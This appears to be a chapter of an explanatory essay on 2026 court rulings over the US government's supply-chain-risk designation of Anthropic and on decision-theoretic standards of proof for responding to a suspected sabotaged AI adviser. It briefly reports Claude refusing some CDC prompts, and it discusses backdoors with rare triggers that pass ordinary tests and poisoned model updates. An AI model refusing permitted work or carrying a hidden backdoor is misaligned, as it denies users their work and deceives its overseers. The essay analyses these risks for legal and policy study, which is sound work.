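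## What courts have required before a supplier is excluded

A government may want to stop using a supplier long before it can prove that the supplier sabotaged anything. In 2026 two American courts ruled on what the government must show to exclude a supplier as a security risk. Both cases were about Anthropic, whose Claude models the US defence department had used since 2024. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington, D.C.

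The rulings in both cases concern sabotage that the government feared, since nobody alleged that Claude had given skewed advice. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply chain risk. Judges in Washington later called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for that decision, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

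### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry had left the department's systems open to attack. Just Security describes it as a way to override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any executive agency can use it. Judges had little precedent to follow. According to Lawfare, the only known earlier public use of either power was in September 2025.

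| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who advises the decision-maker | Senior procurement and information officials, using a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, who must find a "significant" risk |
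| What the decision-maker must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require any in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

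The last row shows why Anthropic sued in two places. A supplier has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the appeals court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Both definitions cover what someone "may" do, so a supplier can be a supply chain risk without having sabotaged anything. Neither law states how likely the sabotage has to be. The finding about less intrusive measures is a test of necessity, so the department should not use these powers if it could reduce the risk enough by testing each new model or buying from another supplier through ordinary procurement.

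### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the challenge to the section 3252 designation on 27 August 2026. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that Hegseth had acted arbitrarily and outside the statute. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for publicly criticising the government. She rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

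The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found nothing in the department's record to show how Anthropic could do any of this. The ministry in the invented case suspects something similar, but it has a log of skewed answers.

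Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation in the course of the litigation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. On 17 March Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions.

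The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. Lin replied that the department decides when to install updates and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss tampering. The department had also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any. Research on backdoors supports the government's argument more than its own evidence did, because a backdoor with a rare trigger can pass ordinary tests. But a backdoor in any supplier's model could pass them too, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

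The government therefore had to rely on its distrust of Anthropic, which it based on the company's public statements, its insistence on the two restrictions and one occasion when an executive questioned a use of Claude. Lin held that the government had not explained why these facts led it to fear covert sabotage. In terms of likelihood ratios, an open quarrel is evidence of future sabotage only if it is more common among suppliers who go on to commit sabotage than among those who do not. The opposite is at least as plausible, since a supplier that planned to tamper with its model would have good reason to sign the contract and avoid attention.

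Lin also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing showed that he had considered any. The statute required him to tell congressional committees which measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent them did not discuss this. Lin thought ordinary procurement was an obvious alternative, particularly because Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government answered that ordinary procurement would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not raised this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already appear to cover risky subcontractors.

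The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that a reorganisation had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, though he did not claim that anyone had changed the regulations. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin treated the email as further evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. Even if Michael was sincere, a negotiator gains leverage by finding the other side dangerous, which is a good reason to have someone else assess the risk.

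Lin concluded that the department had no "articulable basis" to suspect that Anthropic would engage in covert sabotage. She asked only for a reason that the government could state and that was specific to this supplier, which is a lower bar than proof of sabotage or evidence that it was more likely than not. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, and held that open disagreement over a contract does not make a supplier an adversary.

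The judge wrote that the department is free to choose another vendor, and her order allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job.

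Anthropic argued that section 4713 required a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. The majority held instead that a supplier can "otherwise manipulate" a product simply by operating or controlling it. The test, in its words, is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's later petition quotes this passage, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

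The statute's wording partly supports both sides. "Any person" is much broader than "an adversary", and someone can extract data without malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things of the same kind.

The majority's view of intent affected what evidence it required. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the department's version of Claude after deployment. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited times when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C.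 Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a security risk.

The California record describes how, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. Refusals like these show that a model may fail to do what its user wants, but they are very weak evidence that its developer would sabotage it. Every developer can train its model and supply updates, so that ability does not single out Anthropic either.

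The same three judges had signalled in April that they would defer to Secretary Hegseth, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

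Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing, dissented from the September ruling.

The majority also excused the department's procedural shortcuts. Section 4713 lets an agency head who finds an urgent threat to national security act before the supplier can respond, and the majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic immediately. It considered any shortfall harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" his decision. Lin had found that the shortcuts under section 3252 were not harmless, because better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

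The different wording of the statutes can explain why the judges disagreed about intent, but not why they disagreed about less intrusive measures. Both laws require the Secretary to find that such measures are not reasonably available. Lin held that the Secretary had not properly considered this, while the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to his finding. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more in practice for companies that sell Claude-based services to the government because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the government had to win only one of the two cases to put them at risk.

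On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that a law meant for hostile foreign actors could now cover every company that sells to the government. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not announced a decision by then.

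### How far judges should defer

The case for deference is that officials know more than judges about military systems and threats, and are responsible for the consequences if a system fails. Wrongly excluding a supplier is also easier to correct than wrongly keeping one, because a court can restore a supplier's right to compete for contracts but cannot undo a military disaster. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, Thayer (2026) accepts that an appeal to national security should not end judicial review. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses of it.

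This is a good argument for letting the department stop using Claude but a weaker one for a formal designation, because a military that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from a competitor. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors. At the same meeting he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin found that threat hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would poison the model.

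Opponents of broad deference say that it removes the limits Congress set. Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could hide an unwanted function in an update. If that possibility and a loss of trust are enough to justify exclusion, an official can exclude almost any of them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, also criticised the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

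Safety is also at risk. Anthropic told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A government needs its suppliers to report such limits, and they may keep quiet if they could lose their federal business over a public disagreement. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

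Judges can defer to officials on how much damage a sabotaged model would do in a war, which courts are poorly placed to estimate. They are still well able to check whether an independent official assessed the risk, whether the Secretary considered alternatives and whether the supplier saw the unclassified evidence. Deference to expertise also assumes that an expert made the judgement, which was doubtful because a negotiator wrote the assessment after his superior had announced the result.

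### Kaspersky and Hesai

Earlier cases show that the government can exclude a supplier without proving sabotage. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. The department was concerned that the Russian government could use the software's access to agency computers, whether or not Kaspersky cooperated. That December, Congress banned the company's products from federal systems.

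Kaspersky sued, arguing among other things that the ban was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. In November 2018, in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security*, the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because Congress had acted to protect government systems, not to punish the company. The government did not have to show that Kaspersky had ever helped Russian intelligence.

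Two differences make Kaspersky's case a poor precedent for Anthropic's. Antivirus software can read most of the files on a computer and regularly receives updates from its maker, so Kaspersky's access posed a continuing risk. Anthropic has no access to the models the department has installed. Congress also passed the Kaspersky ban itself, so no official had to make the findings that sections 3252 and 4713 require.

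Congress can exclude suppliers more broadly than an official can. It barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that used equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, as Lawfare explains. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, but no such law authorized this, as the government conceded in the California case.

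The D.C. Circuit decided *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* on 18 August 2026, about five weeks before its Anthropic ruling. The defence department had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The label concerns a company's ties to the Chinese military, so the department did not have to show that anyone had tampered with a sensor. Lin, who relied heavily on the decision, reports that the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Together, these effects entitled Hesai to due process.

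The department therefore had to notify Hesai before listing it, disclose the unclassified material it planned to use, and let the company reply at least in writing. It could skip these steps only by showing a specific need for urgency. The court did not assume that a reply would have made no difference. Because it found only procedural errors, however, the court sent the listing back to the department without cancelling it.

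Nine days later Lin applied the same rule to Anthropic. A reply could have mattered in her case, because Michael's assessment rested largely on a misunderstanding about access that Anthropic could have corrected at once. The D.C. Circuit later found that a reply would not have affected Hegseth's decision. That finding is hard to reconcile with the court's approach in *Hesai*, unless the urgent need Hegseth claimed explains the difference.

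### Exclusion for risk and a finding of sabotage

None of these courts decided whether sabotage had occurred. An official can exclude a supplier based on a prediction of what might happen, but to accuse it of sabotage, the official has to show that something did happen and that someone intended it. A government can therefore have enough evidence to exclude a supplier but far too little to accuse it of sabotage.

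In the invented case, the 24% probability that the supplier sabotaged the adviser is too low to support an accusation. But the ministry could reasonably call the risk significant, since 24% is high for a system that advises on war. The ministry's scanner result and the unauthorised change to the training data might also give it the articulable basis that Lin found missing in Anthropic's case.

The ministry might not need evidence of sabotage to exclude the supplier under a law like section 4713. If such a law depends on what a supplier does and not on why, it might cover a supplier whose ordinary training had skewed the model's advice by accident, though no court has decided such a case. The difference between sabotage and accidental bias would still be crucial for an accusation. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, accidental bias would not be enough for an exclusion, because that law is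 about covert acts by an adversary.

When reviewing an exclusion, judges normally ask only whether the official followed the law and had adequate support for the decision. That is much less demanding than deciding the facts afresh, so a court that upholds an exclusion has not itself decided that the supplier is dangerous. It would be wrong to cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling as a finding that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude or probably would.

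The public may read a designation under section 3252 as a finding of hostility, even if the official has found no hostile act, because the section defines a supply chain risk by reference to an adversary. After the announcements about Anthropic, more than 100 of its business customers contacted it to express fear or confusion. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they stayed in place. Because of this kind of harm, *Hesai* requires a fair procedure before the government applies the label, but it does not raise the level of proof.

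A ministry that only wants safer advice can avoid much of this harm by quietly switching suppliers. It usually would not have to find that the old supplier was a security risk, let alone a saboteur.

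## Setting the level of proof for each response

A ministry needs less proof to switch suppliers quietly than to accuse one in public. How much less depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do, and a short calculation turns those harms into a threshold.

### The decision rule

The American legal scholar John Kaplan proposed this calculation for juries in 1968. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains, a jury can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and it may care more about one mistake than the other. The same is true of a ministry that suspects its adviser. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is true, C₁ the cost of acting if it is false, and C₂ the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C₁, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C₂. The ministry should act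 when doing nothing has the higher expected cost:

p × C₂ > (1 − p) × C₁

This rearranges to

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

The threshold depends only on how bad it is to convict an innocent person relative to acquitting a guilty one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, the ordinary standard in civil cases.

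Critics pointed out that correct decisions have costs and benefits too. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, gives an example from the legal scholar Lillquist, who scored a correct conviction at 1, a correct acquittal at 0, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. These scores lower the threshold from 91% to 83%. With other reasonable scores, it could be anywhere from 55% to 95%, even if a false conviction is always ten times as bad as a false acquittal.

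The formula still works if C₁ and C₂ are differences between outcomes. C₁ is then how much worse off the ministry would be if it acted on a false suspicion than if it did nothing. C₂ is how much worse off it would be if it ignored a true suspicion than if it acted. In Lillquist's example these differences are 10 and 2, so the threshold is 10/12, or about 83%. If accusing a guilty supplier would do more harm than silence, for example by wrecking an alliance, C₂ is negative and the ministry should keep quiet even if it is certain.

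### How a standard changes behaviour

Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that conventional standards of proof ignore how people adjust their behaviour to the standard. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people fear a mistaken verdict. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it would prevent, which has very little to do with how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

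Raising the standard of proof can increase the number of innocent people found guilty, because weaker deterrence leads to more offences, and each offence starts an investigation that may end with the wrong person. If a law deterred every offender, anyone convicted would be innocent. A government that banned suppliers on slight evidence might deter some sabotage, but honest companies might avoid defence work or stop reporting flaws in their models.

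Kaplow's objection matters less for the less burdensome responses. He separates judgements about past conduct from decisions about what to allow in future, such as whether to approve a drug. For decisions about the future, he favours weighing the possible consequences by their probability, as doctors do when they give a cheap, safe treatment to patients who have only a small chance of benefiting but reserve a dangerous operation for those who almost certainly need it.

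Withdrawing a model is a decision about the future, because the ministry is choosing whose advice to take next, while an accusation mainly concerns the past. A ban on a supplier concerns both, just as taking away a drunk driver's licence keeps that driver off the road and warns others. In mixed cases like this, Kaplow adds the two sets of effects. The ministry can approximate this by counting lost deterrence in C₂ and the loss of honest suppliers in C₁.

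He also argues for demanding strong evidence when the accuser is a government, because this makes it harder for officials to use the law against their political opponents. The California ruling in Anthropic's favour suggests that a supplier that has criticised the government may need that protection.

### Seven responses and what each requires

An accusation of sabotage consists of five claims: (1) the advice is skewed, (2) the skew depends on a condition, (3) the skew comes from the model, (4) someone put it there on purpose, and (5) a particular party did it. The table ranks seven responses by how much harm they would do if the suspicion were false and how easily the ministry could undo them. The cost ratios in the table are invented.

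| Response | How easily the ministry can undo it | Claims it depends on | C₁ to C₂ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check by a second model or a person | At once | A suspicion of 1 | 1 to 1,999 | 0.05% |
| Suspension for one task | Within days | 1, with 2 to show which task | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Private demand for answers | Easily, unless it warns a saboteur | 1, and some reason to suspect 3 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
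| Withdrawal of the model | Within weeks, at some expense | 1 and 3, if the skew makes the advice unreliable | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Ban on the supplier | Slowly, with lasting harm to the supplier | 1, 3 and a serious risk of 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Public accusation | Hardly at all | All five | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Sanctions | Hardly at all, and the other side may retaliate | All five | 99 to 1 | 99% |

The threshold for a second check is lower than the prior of 1 in 1,000, so the ministry should check crisis advice routinely, even without any suspicion. The ministry can also privately demand answers from the supplier without alleging sabotage, by asking why the model concedes more often to one country and requesting the training records. But it should save its own evidence first, because a guilty supplier might destroy records once it knew of the inquiry.

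Withdrawing the model requires only that its advice be unreliable, whatever the reason. A skew toward concession does not prove this by itself, since the dispute might call for concession. The ministry could have experts judge the answers without knowing which came from the model. It could also set a threshold in advance. Kaplow notes that contracts sometimes fix the defect rate at which a buyer may reject a shipment, and a contract for an AI adviser could similarly set a maximum difference between its answers about matched countries.

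For a ban, the ministry may not need to know whether the supplier or an intruder in its systems made the change, because either could do it again. The law may require more or less proof than this, as the two Anthropic rulings show. An accusation requires the most proof because it asserts all five claims. To be 95% sure of all five, the ministry would have to be about 99% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

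A limited response usually raises the threshold for a more drastic one. Suppose that withdrawing a good model does 1 unit of harm and keeping a bad one does 3, which gives the 25% threshold in the table. If the ministry has already suspended the model from this dispute, keeping a bad model for other work might do only a third of a unit of harm, which raises the threshold for withdrawal to 75%. A ministry can protect itself in stages, an option courts rarely have because they cannot find someone partly guilty in proportion to the evidence.

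A ministry also has to get its advice from somewhere, but it never has to accuse anyone. The MIT notes draw a similar contrast between civil cases, where somebody has to bear the loss from an accident, and criminal cases, where a court that is unsure can decline to punish anybody.

### The thresholds in the invented case

After a scanner flagged the ministry's adviser, the probability of sabotage was 1.8%. This is above the 1% threshold for suspension, so the ministry should stop using the adviser for the dispute. The advice could also be unreliable for other reasons, and adding the chance of a harmful ordinary bias would strengthen the case for suspension.

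The unauthorised change to the training data then raised the probability of sabotage to 47%, with a 24% probability that the supplier was responsible. Both figures are far below the 95% needed for an accusation, though the 47% is just short of the threshold for a ban. Withdrawal depends instead on how likely it is that the extra concessions were bad advice. If experts put that probability at 40%, the ministry could withdraw the model even if it considered sabotage very unlikely.

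The prior affects some of these results much more than others.

| Prior probability of sabotage | Sabotage, after the scanner's flag | Sabotage, after the flag and the unauthorised change | Supplier responsible, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99% | 50% |

All three priors support suspension. The ban depends heavily on the prior. An official who starts at 1 in 10 would ban the supplier on the scanner's flag alone, while one who starts at 1 in 1,000 would not ban it even after both findings. With a prior of 1 in 10, the ministry could also announce that someone had tampered with its adviser, provided that it named nobody. But it could not accuse the supplier, whatever the prior, because the evidence so far cannot raise the probability of the supplier's guilt above 50%. If the supplier then deleted the log of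 the change, an act ten times as probable if it is guilty, the most suspicious official would still put the probability of guilt at only about 91%.

The relative harm of the two possible mistakes matters most when a probability is close to its threshold. A probability of 1.8% means odds of about 1 to 55, so suspension is justified only if leaving a sabotaged adviser in place is more than about 55 times as bad as suspending a sound one. If it were only 49 times as bad, the threshold would be 2% and the scanner's flag would not be enough. The scanner's error rates matter as much. If it catches only 20% of real backdoors, the probability after a flag is 0.4%, and the ministry would need another reason to suspend the adviser, such as the skew itself.

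The decision not to accuse the supplier depends much less on how bad each kind of error is. At 24%, an accusation would be justified only if a false one were less than a third as bad as failing to make a true one. Few governments would accept that weighting for a company whose business depends on trust.

### Waiting for more evidence

*Meeting 13*, a teaching exercise from Linköping University, describes a court that convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 98%. The probability is already above that threshold, and the exercise is to work out how the court should decide whether to pay for more evidence that might change the verdict. Decision theory's general answer is that more evidence is worth getting if it could change the decision and the harm from the mistakes it would prevent outweighs the expense and delay.

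Suppose the probability of sabotage is 47%, and a mistake about the ban in either direction causes a loss of 100 units. If the ministry decides now, it should not impose the ban, and its expected loss is 0.47 × 100, or 47 units. Now suppose an independent audit would give the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not there was sabotage. If the ministry followed the audit, it would be wrong 10% of the time, and its expected loss would be 10 units. The audit is therefore worth 37 units. If each day of delay causes a loss of 1 unit, the ministry should be willing to wait up to 37 days.

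In a crisis, a day of delay might do 10 units of harm because officials are acting on the advice as it arrives. The ministry should then wait less than four days, and a two-week audit would come too late. But if it suspends the adviser first, bad advice can no longer affect the dispute, and delay does less harm. Courts do something similar when they decide whether to order a party to stop an activity until the trial. Kaplow notes that they weigh the probable result of the case against the harm a mistaken order would do to each side.

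A crisis is therefore a reason to suspend the adviser quickly, but it seldom justifies a quick accusation. Once the ministry has stopped relying on the adviser, it can usually postpone an accusation with little harm, while a false one could worsen a dispute already under way. An exception is when other governments are using the same model and need a warning, but the ministry can warn them privately about the behaviour without saying who caused it.

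The same audit would be less useful for deciding whether to accuse the supplier, because even a finding of guilt would raise the probability only from 24% to about 74%, which is still too low for an accusation. Two independent audits that both found guilt would raise it to about 96%. The ministry should either plan a series of tests that could reach the threshold if the supplier is guilty, or accept that it will not make an accusation.

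Even a probability above the threshold may not be enough if obvious evidence is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the legal scholar Nance's argument that a verdict should rest on all the evidence that a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce. For example, a ministry that has not asked for the supplier's access logs is not ready to accuse the supplier.

### Low thresholds and false alarms

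A threshold of 1% will remove many good models. With the scanner in the invented case, the ministry would suspend about 55 sound advisers for every sabotaged one. This is justified if leaving a sabotaged adviser in place does 99 times as much harm as a needless suspension, because 55 needless suspensions then do less harm in total. But that ratio assumes that each suspension is brief and the replacement is adequate. If a suspension during a crisis does twice as much harm because the replacement is worse, the threshold rises to about 2%, and a scanner's flag is no longer enough to justify suspension.

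C₁ should include the risks of the replacement. A second model may also be biased or sabotaged, and tired officials working without a model make mistakes too. Cato Institute's *terrible ifs*, an article on precaution in national security, cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that the precautionary principle is incoherent because no decision about risk can deal with one risk alone.

A low threshold also makes it easier for an adversary to get a useful adviser suspended. To raise the ministry's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to 1%, the adversary needs only one piece of false evidence that the ministry treats as having a likelihood ratio of about 10. A convincing anonymous tip might be enough to remove the adviser in the middle of a crisis. The ministry can make this harder by giving little weight to evidence it cannot check, and by responding to a tip with a second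 opinion before it considers suspension.

The MIT notes warn that a rule that looks sensible for one decision may have bad effects when an institution applies it repeatedly. If the ministry suspended an adviser every month, officials might stop reporting odd answers or stop taking suspensions seriously. The ministry should count its false alarms and adjust the cost ratio if they do more damage than it expected.

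### The one percent doctrine

A low threshold of proof can resemble the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind quotes Cheney as saying that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Cheney reportedly applied the same reasoning to the possibility that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists such a weapon. In a fuller quotation in Commonweal, Cheney added that the matter was "not about our analysis". Suskind considered this separation of action from evidence the main cause of American mistakes in the war on terror.

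The decision rule differs because it treats a 1% chance of sabotage as only a 1% chance. That supports a second check and is borderline for suspending the model, but it does not support anything more drastic. An official who treated 1% as certainty would accuse the supplier as readily as suspend the model, because certainty passes every threshold in the table.

Cheney's reasoning was also selective. Washington Monthly's *the one percent doctrine* (2006) observes that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, points out that the administration reserved this treatment for military and terrorist threats and did not apply it to climate change. The administration must have judged which threats counted without stating how. A ministry that writes down its costs has to make that judgement openly.

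More seriously, the decision rule can justify almost anything if the feared loss is large enough. Suppose that following sabotaged advice could lose a war, which counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, and that a false accusation counts as a loss of 1,000. The threshold for an accusation then appears to be about a 0.1% probability of sabotage.

Suspending the adviser would prevent nearly all of the loss from a war and do a fraction of the harm of an accusation, so it is a mistake to count the whole war as a loss that an accusation would prevent. An accusation would only add the benefits of deterring others and warning other users, which might be worth 50 units. The threshold for accusing is then 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. A large feared loss can therefore justify a less harmful response that removes the danger without justifying a more harmful one that adds little. The ministry should also consider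 the large losses an accusation could cause, because falsely accusing a foreign state could start the war the ministry fears.

This reply fails if no mild response would work. If a model controlled something that the ministry could not switch off, the ministry might have to take drastic action even when the probability of sabotage was low. It does not face that problem with an adviser whose recommendations officials can ignore.

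### Who sets the costs

Officials who want a particular answer can get it by choosing how much weight to give each kind of error. Even honest people disagree widely about these weights. Jellema describes a study by Scurich and John, who asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists about the use of restraints in hospitals. The median former patient thought that one needless use was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, which implies a threshold above 99%. The median psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses, which implies a threshold of 12.5%.

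Jellema concludes that surveys will not find an agreed set of costs, and proposes another method. The decision-maker lists the costs and benefits of each outcome, gives them numbers, calculates the threshold and asks whether it is reasonable. If it isn't, the decision-maker looks for a mistake in the numbers and recalculates. Jellema's first attempt, for an imaginary law that would detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years, gave a threshold of about 10%. He thought this was far too low, and realized he had used a ratio meant for detaining someone for three days to prevent a murder.

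A dishonest official could use the same method to adjust the numbers until they supported the decision he wanted. The ministry can limit this by setting its thresholds before the test results arrive, and by giving that job to someone who is neither investigating the model nor negotiating with the supplier. It can also publish the ratio of harms at which each decision would change. An official who wanted to accuse the supplier at 24% would then have to argue that a false accusation is less than a third as bad as failing to accuse a guilty supplier.

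Some scholars would rather keep such numbers out of legal decisions. Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that the usefulness of mathematical methods at trial had been greatly exaggerated and that they conflict with other important values. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends their use and argues that judges should minimise the expected costs of injustice. Tribe feared that jurors would defer to precise figures over their own judgement. The ministry's figures could have the same effect on a minister, so whoever presents them should say which are measured and which are guesses.

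### The gatecrasher paradox

Suppose 96% of skewed models from one country's suppliers had turned out to be sabotaged by those suppliers. A newly discovered skew in a model from that country would then pass the 95% threshold before anyone examined the model. Most people would still think it wrong to accuse the supplier.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar puzzle in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who climbed the fence. For any one spectator, the probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, just over the civil standard. Yet it seems absurd that the organisers could win a case against him on that figure alone. They could then win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

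Ross's *Recent work on the proof paradox* surveys attempts to explain what is wrong. Some focus on the link between the evidence and the truth. The rodeo figures would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, so a verdict based on them is not sensitive to what he did. Critics reply that strictly requiring sensitivity would make every false verdict unjustified, even one based on several convincing witnesses who were all mistaken.

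Martin Smith, a philosopher, asks whether an error would need a special explanation. If an eyewitness wrongly says that she saw the spectator climb the fence, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If the statistics point to a spectator who paid, no special explanation is needed, because the figures already include 499 people who paid. But Smith's test also excludes a DNA match with no other evidence, and Di Bello, another critic, worries that it would exclude fingerprints.

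Some philosophers argue that blaming someone requires believing that he did wrong, and that high confidence is not enough. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher point out that if statistics alone can make someone liable, he has less reason to behave well. In the ministry's case, an honest supplier in the suspect country would face the same accusation as a dishonest one whenever its model showed a skew.

Some scholars argue that the probability is lower than it seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaye holds that when a party offers only statistics, the lack of other evidence is itself suspicious and should lower the probability. This argument works well against a ministry that could have examined the model and did not, but less well against the rodeo's organisers, who had no better evidence to find. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, note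 that in such cases the probability comes almost entirely from a single statistical model. The ministry's 24% has a similar weakness, since it depends on assumed figures.

Cheng (2013) argues in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that the civil standard should compare the two sides' accounts instead of asking whether one is more than 50% likely. On Ross's reading, bare statistics fail Cheng's test because they fit both accounts equally well. The figure of 499 payers is equally probable whether or not this spectator paid.

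A few scholars reject the intuition against relying on statistics, partly because eyewitnesses are often less reliable than people think. Courts sometimes accept statistics too. When patients could not tell which company had made the drug that harmed them, some American courts divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. But those courts were deciding who should pay for an injury that someone had to bear, which is closer to withdrawing a model than to accusing its supplier of sabotage.

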